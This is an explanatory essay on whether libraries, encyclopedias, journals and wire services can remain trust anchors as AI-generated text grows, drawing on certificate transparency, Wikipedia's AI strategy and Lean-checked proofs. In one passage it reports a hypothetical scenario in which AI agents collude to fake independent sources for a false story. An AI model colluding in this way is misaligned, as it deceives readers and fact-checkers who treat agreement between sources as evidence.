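# Can human curation institutions scale as trust anchors in an AI-saturated information ecosystem?

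## How human curation works, and what it means to anchor trust

Human curation means selecting, checking, correcting and removing material according to stated rules, before or after other people rely on it. Encyclopedias, libraries, scholarly journals and wire services (news agencies such as AP, Reuters and AFP, which sell the same reports to many outlets) do this work year after year and answer for the result. They can all be called curation institutions, though their methods differ considerably.

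People need curation institutions because they learn most of what they know from others. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) starts from the premise that no one has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone relies on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other specialists. A reader who cannot check a claim can at least find out who checked it and under what rules.

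Language models let people produce plausible text with little effort, but reading it unaided takes as long as ever. Developers also train and test AI systems on curated material, and the systems quote it to their users. This raises the question of whether human curators can keep supplying the reference points that everyone else uses to check their claims. Some people want to protect the existing institutions, some would hand most of the checking to machines, and some would rather not depend on any single institution. Much depends on what the checking involves.

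### Encyclopedias

Encyclopaedia Britannica, founded in Edinburgh in 1768, set the older pattern. Editors draw up a list of subjects, commission a recognised authority to write on each, and edit the articles before publishing them. In the print era, a mistake they missed stayed in the volumes until a later printing.

Nupedia, which opened in March 2000, tried to follow that pattern on the web with volunteers. Each article had to pass seven stages: assignment, finding a lead reviewer, lead review, open review, lead copyediting, open copyediting and final approval. The first article to get through, on atonality, came out in summer 2000. In his 2005 memoir, *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*, editor-in-chief Larry Sanger counts "just over 20" articles after 18 months and about 25 by early winter 2001, with perhaps 150 more drafts in the pipeline.

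Nupedia's failure is good evidence against a long chain of unpaid approvals and weaker evidence against expert review as such, though it is usually cited as proof that expert review cannot scale. Sanger blames the complicated procedure, the lack of money for paid organisers after the dot-com crash, and neglect once Wikipedia began to take up the working week. He designed much of the system, so his account should be discounted somewhat. Even by that account, he and the founder, Jimmy Wales, could both see by about December 2000, before Wikipedia existed, that the seven-stage process would be too slow. At the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a specialist writes and maintains each entry under peer review. It had 1,774 entries by August 2022, after 27 years of work in one discipline.

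Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a side project to supply Nupedia with drafts. Unlike Nupedia, which reviewed articles before publishing them, Wikipedia lets anyone edit most articles, and changes appear immediately and are checked afterwards. It had 18,000 articles within a year, according to a *Wired* count that Sanger reprints.

In outline, each edit to English Wikipedia appears in a public feed of recent changes, where software reverts the most obvious vandalism and volunteers called patrollers look through the rest. Editors who have the article on a personal watchlist also see the change, and any of them can undo it. Other volunteers review new articles, and the site tells search engines to ignore each one until a reviewer approves it or 90 days pass. The main standard is verifiability, which means that a reader must be able to find each claim in the source cited for it. An editor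 who can't find a claim there may tag the sentence or remove it. If a whole article looks unfit, anyone can nominate it for deletion. Editors then debate the case in public for about a week before an administrator weighs the discussion and decides, though blatant cases go faster. Patrollers now also deal with AI-written drafts.

Under Wikipedia's verifiability rule, an editor needs to know only whether a reliable publication supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so most of Wikipedia's reliability comes from journals, books and newspapers.

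### Libraries

Librarians judge a book as a whole, beginning with selection, and hardly ever check its individual claims. A library writes down what it collects and for whom, and its staff choose books within that policy based on reviews, publishers' reputations and readers' requests. Many university libraries also arrange for a bookseller to automatically ship whatever fits an agreed profile.

A cataloguer then records the item's author, edition, subject headings and shelf number. Libraries share these records, so an hour of one cataloguer's time can serve thousands of collections. Readers use the records to tell the third edition from the fourth, or a real book from an invented title.

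The last step is withdrawal, which librarians call weeding. Staff remove items that are worn out, unread, superseded or wrong. A public library should not keep a thirty-year-old guide to drug doses where a patient might use it, but a research library may well keep it as evidence of what doctors once believed.

### Journals

A journal editor reads each submission first and rejects many without consulting anyone else, which is called desk rejection. For the rest, the editor looks for referees, usually two or three researchers in the same field, who typically work unpaid and anonymously. They judge whether the methods support the conclusions and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor makes the decision, and most papers that aren't rejected go back to their authors for at least one round of changes.

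Referees read the manuscript but seldom go through the raw data and almost never repeat the experiment, so an author who fabricates competently has a fair chance of getting past them. Problems they miss have to be caught after publication. If the findings turn out to be unreliable, the journal retracts the paper, which normally stays in the record with a notice telling readers not to rely on it. All of this takes months, and rising submissions make the wait for referees longer.

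### Wire services

A wire service produces its own material and works within minutes. A reporter goes to the scene, calls people, obtains documents, and writes a report that names its sources where possible. An editor questions anything doubtful before releasing the report. Urgent news may go out as a single line, which reporters expand over the next few hours.

Newspapers, broadcasters and websites buy the agency's reports and often run them word for word. They mostly don't check the reports again, because not having to is a large part of what they are paying for. When a report proves wrong, the agency sends the same customers a correction or, if the error is bad enough, a notice to "kill" the story. Each customer then has to correct or remove its own copy, and copies that have spread beyond those customers stay up.

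### What a trust anchor is

The term *trust anchor* comes from computer security, where it has a strict meaning. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as an authoritative entity "for which trust is assumed". Another definition in the same entry describes a key that is trusted because it was built into hardware or software, or delivered by a separate secure route, rather than because another trusted party vouches for it.

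Web browsers rely on cryptographic keys whenever an address begins with "https". Each private key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify signatures made with the private key. A certificate authority is an organisation that signs certificates, each of which ties a public key to a web domain. According to Certificate Transparency, a project that monitors these authorities, an authority keeps its most important private keys, the root keys, in vault-like facilities and uses them to sign a small number of intermediate certificates. The intermediates' keys then sign the certificates of ordinary websites. When someone visits a site, the browser checks the signature on the site's certificate, then the signature on the certificate above it, and so on until it reaches a root, which has no certificate above it and is on the browser's built-in list.

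Let's Encrypt, the world's largest certificate authority by certificates issued, uses vaults and ceremonies to protect a handful of signatures and leaves the rest to software. *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) describes the ceremony at which Let's Encrypt created two new roots, which issued three intermediates each. The authority often issues ten million certificates in a day and protects nearly a billion sites, according to the Internet Security Research Group (2025), the nonprofit that runs it.

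A trust anchor is any source whose reliability people take as given and use as a basis for trusting other claims. A fact-checker who settles a dispute by opening a Reuters report is using Reuters as a trust anchor. A company that scores its AI model against an answer key written by experts is using the answer key in the same way.

The analogy is imperfect. A signature either verifies or fails, but a citation only works if someone opens the source and finds the claim there. A certificate also shows only that the holder of a key controls a domain, so even a fraudulent shop can have a valid one, whereas an encyclopedia article makes dozens of claims of uneven quality. And human curation rarely has a true root. Wikipedia relies on newspapers, which rely partly on wire services, which rely on their reporters and the officials those reporters quote. People stop checking at some point because going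 further would take too much effort.

### When a root fails

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose signatures browsers accepted worldwide. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report for the Dutch government, reconstructs its collapse. An intruder entered the outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and hired investigators. By the end of July, it believed it had contained the problem.

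DigiNotar had missed a certificate for google.com. For weeks, an attacker used it to intercept connections between Google and its users, probably reading their traffic and possibly collecting their passwords. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, but treats that number as a very rough guide to how many people were affected. Someone posted the certificate online on 28 August, bringing it to public notice.

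The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The uncertainty about what else had been forged did more damage than the known forgeries. The intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers, and the logs, which were stored on those servers, showed signs of tampering. Suspicious entries were therefore only weak evidence, and the investigators could infer nothing from their absence. Because a forged certificate might look the same as a genuine one, every certificate from the affected authorities had to be withdrawn, including the genuine ones. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots from their lists, and the company went bankrupt in September.

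The remedy was to move the record of certificates from the authorities to public logs. Google launched the first one in March 2013, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. Before a certificate goes into use, the authority now submits a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. Chrome has required this for certificates issued since May 2018, and Apple followed that October.

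Logs only grow, and outsiders can verify this. The log computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every certificate, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, repeating this with the results until a single fingerprint remains, which it signs. Altering or deleting an old entry would change that final fingerprint. Proving that a certificate is in the log takes about one fingerprint per round of pairing, or roughly 30 for a log with a billion entries. Anyone can run a monitor that makes these checks, and domain owners can sign up for an alert whenever a certificate for their domain appears.

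A log makes a bad certificate very hard to hide, but it does not stop an authority from issuing one, and someone has to monitor the log. According to Certificate Transparency, the logs exposed backdated certificates from the Chinese authority WoSign and thousands of improper ones from Symantec in the United States, and both lost the browsers' trust. Izenpe, a log operator in Spain, also lost that trust after it inadvertently produced two conflicting versions of its log.

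Wikipedia is the curation institution that comes closest to this arrangement, because its edit histories and deletion debates are mostly public. Journals publish retraction notices, but many keep their referees' reports private, and outsiders normally can't see why a wire editor released a story. If one decision at such an institution turns out to have been corrupted by fraud or capture (control by an interest the institution is supposed to be independent of), readers are in something like Fox-IT's position, with no good way to tell which other decisions were sound.

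### Three meanings of "scale"

People who ask whether human curation can scale may mean any of three things, and they often switch between them. Review capacity is the number of items an institution can check properly in a given time. Coverage is the range of subjects it deals with. Reliance is the number of people or machines that use each check.

Let's Encrypt's roots have almost no review capacity, in that they sign almost nothing, but reliance on them is enormous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has narrow coverage by design. Nupedia failed on review capacity, reliance and coverage. Wikipedia's coverage is very wide but has gaps. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) cites research showing that women and people of colour are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men, and that many topics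 are treated superficially.

People do, however, rely heavily on Wikipedia. Hill and Shaw describe a 2009 study that found citations to it in hundreds of US federal court opinions, and other work suggesting that a huge share of successful web searches would fail without it. Researchers have also measured Wikipedia's influence by experiment. One group improved the articles on a random set of small European cities, and tourism there rose compared with cities whose articles were left alone. Another group improved randomly chosen articles about scientific studies. Later papers tended to cite the studies mentioned in those articles more often, and the wording of those papers shifted too. All this was written in 2019, before chatbots began drawing on Wikipedia as well.

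So an institution can fail on review capacity and succeed on reliance. A journal that referees a few hundred papers a year doesn't help with the millions of documents it never sees, but it may still anchor a field if people check other claims against those papers. Its errors then spread as widely as its sound work. Checking faster and less carefully is therefore a bad tradeoff for an anchor, because it raises the false acceptance rate, the share of unsound items that pass, where each mistake reaches the most people.

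### How much published text is AI-generated

AI-written text most directly affects review capacity, and there are now some decent measurements of how common it is. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers, dated June to September 2025, through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% altogether. At papers with a circulation above 100,000, the combined figure was 1.7%. Of 200 flagged articles the team checked by hand, only seven disclosed any use of AI.

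The estimate depends on one detector, Pangram, which two of the paper's authors helped create. An outside evaluation put Pangram's false positive rate at 0.08%, which would yield about 150 wrongly flagged articles here, far too few to explain the roughly 17,000 it flagged. The "mixed" label is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a model drafted half the article or only tidied a few paragraphs.

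*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors, and that the growth is speeding up. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, looked only at articles and listicles. Its report, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, finds that about half of new ones are primarily AI-generated, a share that has been flat since early 2025. The sample was 55,400 English-language pages, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The two trends may differ partly because Graphite leaves out other kinds of page, and text that a person wrote and a model only edited.

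Text from a model can be sound. Weather reports had the highest average AI score of any newspaper topic, and drafting a forecast from official data is a reasonable use of software. But when Russell and colleagues checked facts, they found invented claims in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated, about eight times the rate in articles labelled human-written.

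## The case for protecting human institutions as the anchor

People usually believe a claim more readily when several sources report it independently. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research worry that AI agents could create the appearance of such agreement without any independent sources. In one of their scenarios, an agent writing about market sentiment picks up a made-up story about a company's collapse and reports it as news, and other systems repeat the report. Agents could also collude to publish text that appears to come from many unrelated authors. A fact-checker might then find a dozen sources for a false claim, and would need at least a few sources that could be trusted for reasons other than their agreement. Advocates of protection think libraries, encyclopedias and universities can be those sources if people stay in charge of them.

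### Knowledge sanctuaries

Marchal and colleagues suggest creating "knowledge sanctuaries", which are "curated, human-vetted, and protected datasets" of foundational scientific, historical and cultural knowledge. They would serve as ground truth, meaning the reference answers or records developers treat as correct when training or testing an AI system. Local and global consortia of libraries, universities and cultural heritage organisations would maintain these datasets.

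That is almost the entire proposal, which takes up one tentative sentence ("we could also envisage") of a long paper. The paper calls for "public and private stakeholders" to invest in librarians, editors, journalists and other knowledge workers. It suggests a direction but does not specify who would pay for a sanctuary, who would choose its contents, or how to remove mistakes.

The paper offers the sanctuaries as a counter to mass-produced synthetic content but doesn't explain how the keepers would protect them. Tampering is fairly easy to deal with, since the keepers could publish hashes of the data, as certificate logs do. Keeping AI-written material out is harder, because someone has to establish where each item came from. Restricting access would undermine the collection's purpose, because fewer people could check claims against it.

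Selecting what to include quickly becomes difficult. Jimmy Wales told Thoma (2026), in *Jimmy Wales*, that English speakers find it almost obvious that the Wright brothers invented the aeroplane, while people in some other countries tell the story differently. A sanctuary could record the rival accounts. Marchal and colleagues might well prefer that, since they note that standards of evidence vary between cultures and want communities to have a say in how AI systems represent their knowledge. But developers would then have no single right answer to score a model against. If the keepers picked one account, they would gain a good deal of influence over the answers everyone gets from AI systems, and governments and companies would have a reason to pressure them.

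### Why people should have the last word

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced its AI strategy in April 2025. In *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia's humans first*, Albon and Zia answered a question about when the Foundation would replace human curation with AI: "We're not." According to Data Phoenix's *The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy focuses on supporting rather than replacing editors*, the Foundation considered two other options. It decided against continuing to use AI only here and there because it expected convincing, easily generated text to overload editors. It rejected investing in AI-written content because of the errors and biases, and because volunteers might be discouraged. It chose instead to build tools that help editors with jobs such as moderation, translation and introducing newcomers.

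This argument rests partly on editors' limited capacity. The strategy, as quoted in The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers*, warns that editors won't be able to keep up if the Foundation invests in new content before moderation. Wales told Thoma that 60,000 to 80,000 people edit regularly worldwide, and that about 5,000 of them do most of the work. But the strategy allows that the balance may shift and doesn't rule out AI-written content for good, so its position is less firm than "We're not" suggests.

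Chris Albon, who co-wrote the announcement and directs machine learning at the Foundation, gave a more basic reason at a conference panel in July 2026, transcribed on archive.tw (2026). AI developers often tell Albon that AI could write Wikipedia, since Wikipedia is text and AI writes text. Albon replies that the sentences come last, after volunteers have found sources, judged them and argued about them. The one example given at the panel was Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, which cited the Kremlin in an article on Russia. This example is weak because one bad citation doesn't show how often Grokipedia gets sources wrong, and a simple list of suspect publishers would have caught it. Albon's description of the volunteers' work is more persuasive, but it doesn't show that only people can do that work, and Albon claimed only that language models are "not there yet".

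Wales's objection is about errors. In June 2026 he told AFP that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He told Thoma that models do worst on obscure subjects and make believable mistakes, such as getting the name of a celebrity's relative wrong or inventing an album. He gave no figures in either interview and didn't compare models with human newcomers, who make plenty of mistakes and whom Wikipedia allows to edit directly. If the case for human curation rested on error rates alone, it would fail once models became more accurate than newcomers, which they may already be on well-documented subjects.

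R. David Lankes, a professor of librarianship at the University of Texas at Austin, bases his argument more on what a librarian can do when someone doubts a source. In a talk reported by the publishing journalist Jane Friedman, he called librarians "trusted humans" who can vouch for a source because their library holds it, they know where it came from, and they can check the shelf. He also thinks that questioning everything they read would exhaust people, and that a library can do some of that work for them. Students have learned to be sceptical of AI answers, he says, but tend to believe what the library tells them. Their belief doesn't make the library right, and it may not last. Noe, Gibson and Monnier (2025) warn their fellow American library workers not to take public trust for granted in *Library Workers in Times of Hype*.

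Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar case for universities. They open with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two researchers at Google DeepMind for predicting protein structures. Private laboratories now have the data, computing power and talent to lead AI research, so Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete with them at the frontier and put more effort into judging the quality of research, tracking where findings came from and whether others can reproduce them, and acting as a counterweight to private interests.

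They also point out that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce the results of proprietary models. This is a serious obstacle, because curators who can't access a model can't certify much about what it produced. People who no longer work at the frontier may also become worse at judging those who do.

All these advocates have an interest in the outcome. Wales founded the encyclopedia he defends, Chesterman and Loy hold senior university posts, and Google would presumably be among the main users of any knowledge sanctuary. That is a reason to set out what their case assumes and what evidence would count against it.

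### Someone answers for the errors

Wales told Thoma about a new editor on German Wikipedia who added book references with ISBNs (the numbers that identify published books) that at first seemed to contain typing errors. The books turned out not to exist. The editor explained that an AI tool had generated the references and apologised. The editor wasn't banned, but would have been for continuing.

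Other editors could question this person, look through everything else the account had added and, if necessary, exclude them. DigiNotar's investigators had no such record to rely on, which is why every certificate had to be rejected. Wikipedia's editors can do this without knowing anyone's legal name, as long as they can trace the edits to one account.

This premise fails if people routinely put their names to work they haven't read, and some already do. Chesterman and Loy mention a 2024 article in a peer-reviewed materials science journal that began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Apparently none of the people responsible, including the named authors and peer reviewers, had looked properly at the first sentence.

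Accountability would also no longer be a reason to prefer human curators if a court or a customer could make AI developers pay for their models' false statements. Marchal and colleagues want agents to carry verifiable credentials that could identify the owner or developer and the model version, which might make this possible.

### The rules and corrections are public

Wales's main complaint to Thoma about Musk's encyclopedia was that outsiders don't know how it produces its content, what data the model was trained on or what instructions it received. On Wikipedia, they can read the rules, the arguments and the previous versions. A librarian writing in Public Libraries Online similarly objects that generative AI presents information with no visible chain of sources. That is less true than it was, since many chatbots now link to pages they have searched. But Marchal and colleagues note that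 how a model weighs conflicting sources remains largely opaque.

Many other human institutions are less open than Wikipedia, as Renée DiResta observed when interviewing Jimmy Wales for Lawfare. Wikipedia's openness is therefore no reason to trust journals or wire services.

One test of the premise would be to give outsiders an institution's published rules and a sample of old cases, and ask them to predict the decisions. If they did no better than chance, the rules would have no real bearing on the decisions. Another test would be to track how long corrections take to reach chatbots. Netha Hussain, a physician who edits Wikipedia's medical articles, told the July panel that AI systems show her work to many people who never see the citations behind it. If Wikipedia corrects a drug dose and chatbots keep giving the old one for months, the correction does little for people who rely on chatbots.

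### People and models make different mistakes

A second check is most useful when the second checker doesn't share the first one's blind spots. When a human checks a model's claims, the share that are wrong but accepted is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the checker misses. Suppose a model gets 5% of claims wrong, and a human checker normally misses a fifth of errors. If the model's errors are no harder to spot than other errors, 1% of claims are wrong but accepted. If they are so plausible that the checker misses four-fifths of them, the figure is 4%, and checking has helped very little.

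The same arithmetic shows why a person might be a better checker than a more accurate machine. Suppose a second model normally misses only a tenth of errors but misses half of those the first model makes, because the two learned from much the same text. Then 2.5% of claims are still wrong after checking, compared with 1% for the human in the favourable case. Marchal and colleagues write that models trained on overlapping data for similar goals may converge on similar behaviour, which is a reason to expect them to miss the same errors.

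These numbers are invented, and the argument badly needs real ones. Wales's remarks count against it to some extent, because people tend to miss believable errors. Human and model errors also have common causes. Developers train their models on Wikipedia, and BBC Science Focus' *How AI could soon be used by Wikipedia, according to its founder* reports that Wales thinks Wikipedia could contribute to bias in AI. If a model has learned a mistake from a Wikipedia article, checking the model against that article won't reveal it. Editors who research with chatbots create the same problem in reverse when they copy a model's mistakes into Wikipedia.

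The premise is easier to defend when the checker uses different evidence. No one can tell an invented ISBN from a real one by how plausible it looks, but a librarian can search for the book, which is the useful part of Lankes's remark about going to look. However, an AI agent with access to a good catalogue could run the same search. To refute the premise, researchers would need to give the same set of model errors to human curators and to other models, each with their usual tools, and find that the curators caught no more errors than the models did, or caught the same ones.

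### One check serves many users

Careful human work is expensive, so it is most worthwhile where many people rely on the result, as with a Wikipedia article on a common disease that both readers and chatbots use. But reuse is highest on subjects where models are already most reliable. Wales says a chatbot will probably answer a question about Taylor Swift accurately, but starts to invent things when asked about lesser-known subjects. Few people look up any one of those subjects, so each check helps far fewer readers. Sources are also getting scarcer. Wales told Thoma that it's often easier to write about a city as it was in 1975, when it had a local newspaper, than about the same city now. A sanctuary of "foundational" knowledge would also be weakest on the subjects where models are least reliable, and might be more useful as a clean record for training and testing models than as a place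 to look up doubtful claims.

Researchers could check this by taking a large sample of questions people ask AI systems, finding those the systems get wrong, and measuring what share of them a curated source answers correctly. If the share were small, the institutions might still be reliable, but they would be little help with the questions AI systems get wrong.

### How much help curators may take from AI

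Advocates of human curation disagree about how much of the work people must do themselves, and some librarians take the strictest position. In a Book Industry Study Group survey that Friedman describes, about 34% of library respondents said they were ethically opposed to using AI. About a third of them did not use it and had no plans to, compared with 20% across the whole publishing supply chain. Lankes held focus groups with "never AI" librarians who could explain how language models work and why they considered them unreliable, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain their opposition. They also thought that adopting AI would give the public the wrong idea of what a library is.

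Lankes himself is more permissive. In UT Austin iSchool's *The Humans in the Loop* (2026), he wants librarians to advise AI developers and look after the quality of the data their systems use. In the talk that Friedman reported, he also described a music collection at the University of Texas with thousands of recordings that users effectively couldn't find, because the library couldn't afford to catalogue them fully. A team had AI write short records, each with a confidence score for the identification. Staff could then review the lowest-scoring records first and fully catalogue the most-used items themselves. The realistic alternative was no record at all, so this use of AI is much easier to justify than letting it rewrite articles that volunteers already maintain.

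Wales would let AI agents alert editors to niche news they might otherwise miss, and he expects the community to approve some AI bots, but he would not give AI final authorship. The Foundation already allows software to act alone in one narrow job. Its AutoModerator tool reverts an edit when the estimated probability of vandalism passes a threshold set by each language community. Albon recalls the threshold on Turkish Wikipedia being about 0.985. No person sees the edit before the tool reverts it, so people are responsible for the threshold rather than each decision. Marchal and colleagues go further, imagining agents that automate fact-checking and keep knowledge bases continuously up to date alongside their human-vetted sanctuaries.

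The more of this an institution adopts, the more carefully it has to show readers which parts a person has checked. Information Matters' *When Search Starts Answering* (2026) describes how a smooth summary written by a library's own search tool can look like a complete and balanced account from the library, when it may reflect patchy coverage and ranking rules the reader never sees. Readers who trust the library because of its librarians will probably trust the summary too, even if no librarian has read it.

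## The case for letting machines do most of the checking

People who favour machine checking agree with defenders of human curation that there is far more text than people can check, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Human checkers are slow and often disagree with one another. In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) sorted 594,172 citations from encyclopedia articles into eight types of source, such as journalism and academic work. At a minute each, this would have taken one person about five working years. They used a language model instead, then had another model repeat 400 of the classifications and two people repeat 200 of those.

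The models agreed on 82% of their sample. The people agreed on 90% of the citations where the models had agreed and 30% of those where the models had differed, or about 79% overall after weighting. On this task, two people were no more consistent with each other than two models were. But on the 15 citations where the models differed and the people agreed, the main model matched the people only three times. Agreement between models is therefore a decent guide to which items can skip human review, at least for sorting sources by type, which is much easier than judging whether a claim is true.

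Machine checking is also cheap. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, estimates that a good model could examine a social media post and draft a correction for one to ten cents. The same money would buy two to eighteen seconds of work from a person paid $20 an hour. Forethought calls its numbers very rough but expects costs to fall if model prices keep dropping.

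A checker doesn't have to be human to be reliable. Browsers verify certificates automatically, and people trust them because they rarely accept a bad one. If a model accepts fewer false claims than the volunteer it replaces, and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the models whose text it checks, insisting on the volunteer lets more false claims through.

### From a claim to a verdict

One of the five tools Forethought proposes extends Community Notes, the feature on X that shows a correction with a post once readers across the political spectrum have rated it helpful. In Forethought's version, a model examines whatever someone is reading online, decides whether it needs a note and drafts one with sources. A classifier predicts whether a large consensus of readers would find the note helpful, and if so the browser shows it immediately. Readers' actual ratings then provide a check on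 the predictions. In a mock-up, someone reading about data centres and a water crisis sees a card explaining that farming contaminated the water. Because the classifier predicts what readers will agree on, the tool would do badly on subjects where most readers are wrong.

Forethought suggests a tool for detecting misleading wording. It would split an article into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the passages the article cites, and run classifiers trained to spot faults such as selective quotation. It would then rank the faults by severity and highlight those most worth a reader's attention. Checking an hour's worth of reading would take about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and cost at least $1, perhaps hundreds of dollars. Few readers would pay that, but a newspaper could pay once for all its readers.

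A reliability tracker would assess the person making a claim by collecting their past statements and sorting a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises. A model would compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person did, then rate the person on each type. On disputed subjects, Forethought's best guess is to label the claim controversial or let users name the sources they trust.

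The most ambitious tool, provenance tracing, would break a document into single claims and follow each one's citations back towards the original evidence. It would score the sources at every level, look for circular citations and conflicts of interest, and store the results in a public database. Forethought concedes that errors may accumulate as models build on earlier model output. If a model got each link right 95% of the time, it would get a ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time.

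The remaining proposal is to test the models themselves. One test would change only the company named in a question, to see whether a model answers more favorably about its own developer.

Ben Goldhaber's *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* describes a "full epistemic stack" that resembles provenance tracing but postpones judgments about trust. Software would record where an observation came from and who made it, with a cryptographic guarantee if the stakes justify one. It would then map the inferences leading from the observation to the claim, along with objections and rival positions. Readers, or the applications they use, would decide whom to trust only at the end, because people weigh evidence differently and a system that imposes one probability on everyone is unlikely to catch on. Goldhaber also imagines several bodies like public libraries maintaining the maps for different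 subjects, which would give curation institutions a role again.

All of these designs still need a trust anchor. Forethought's tools rely on readers' ratings, primary sources or the user's own choice of sources, and Goldhaber's relies on recorded observations. Machines would do the tracing and comparing, which is most of the labour, but someone would still have to supply the material they check claims against.

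### Computer-checked proof

Mathematicians can already hand over nearly all of the checking to programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B", for example, is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. When an author applies the function, a program called the kernel checks that the input is a proof of A, and rejects the step if it is a proof of something that merely resembles A. The kernel checks the entire proof this way, down to the definitions and axioms. An author can fill a gap with the word "sorry", but Lean then reports that the proof is incomplete.

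The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether a model or a professor wrote it. Checking a proof is also far quicker than writing one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel that checks all of mathlib, Lean's shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds.

Until recently, the most laborious part of machine checking was translating human proofs into Lean or a similar language. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its models had written in 11 days.

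The company Axiom Math then took on the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and finite groups are made up of simple ones roughly as whole numbers are made up of primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

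The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were trivial, such as typographical errors or mistakes in tables, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that this proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof. Human mathematicians did fairly well, with about one noteworthy problem for every 440 pages and a correct conclusion. But the flaw survived for forty years in one of the most important proofs of the twentieth century, and until someone repaired it, nobody had a valid reason to think that step was sound. The agents also had a human proof to follow. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues,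 lists 715 papers and books on the project's page.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that Lean's kernel wrongly accepted. An older version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the fault, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Ordinary use still relies on the official one alone, but users can recheck a proof with all of them, and a false proof would then pass only if every kernel accepted it. One of the four has a mathematical proof of its own consistency, which Claude models wrote under close human supervision.

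Hardly anyone will read 43 million lines of code, so most people who accept the result are trusting Lean. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That's fair, but Lean is about as good as an authority can be, because its rules are public and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

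### Matching the statement to what people meant

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, gives this warning and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code written to mislead.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, gives an example of a misstated theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but a careless author could state it in Lean for "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed even though it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People tend to notice this kind of mistake because they can't prove a false statement. It is more dangerous to misstate a theorem in a way that makes it easier to prove, because Lean accepts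 the proof and readers believe something stronger than what Lean checked.

For Axiom's theorem, Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and he has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made it unprovable. Even so, people need to read only about one line in 7,700, and the kernel checks the rest.

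People still have to read those lines. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

A Lean proof may also follow a different argument from the paper it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations for fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes its own statement, but it doesn't show that the reasoning in the accompanying paper is correct.

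### Fields without a proof checker

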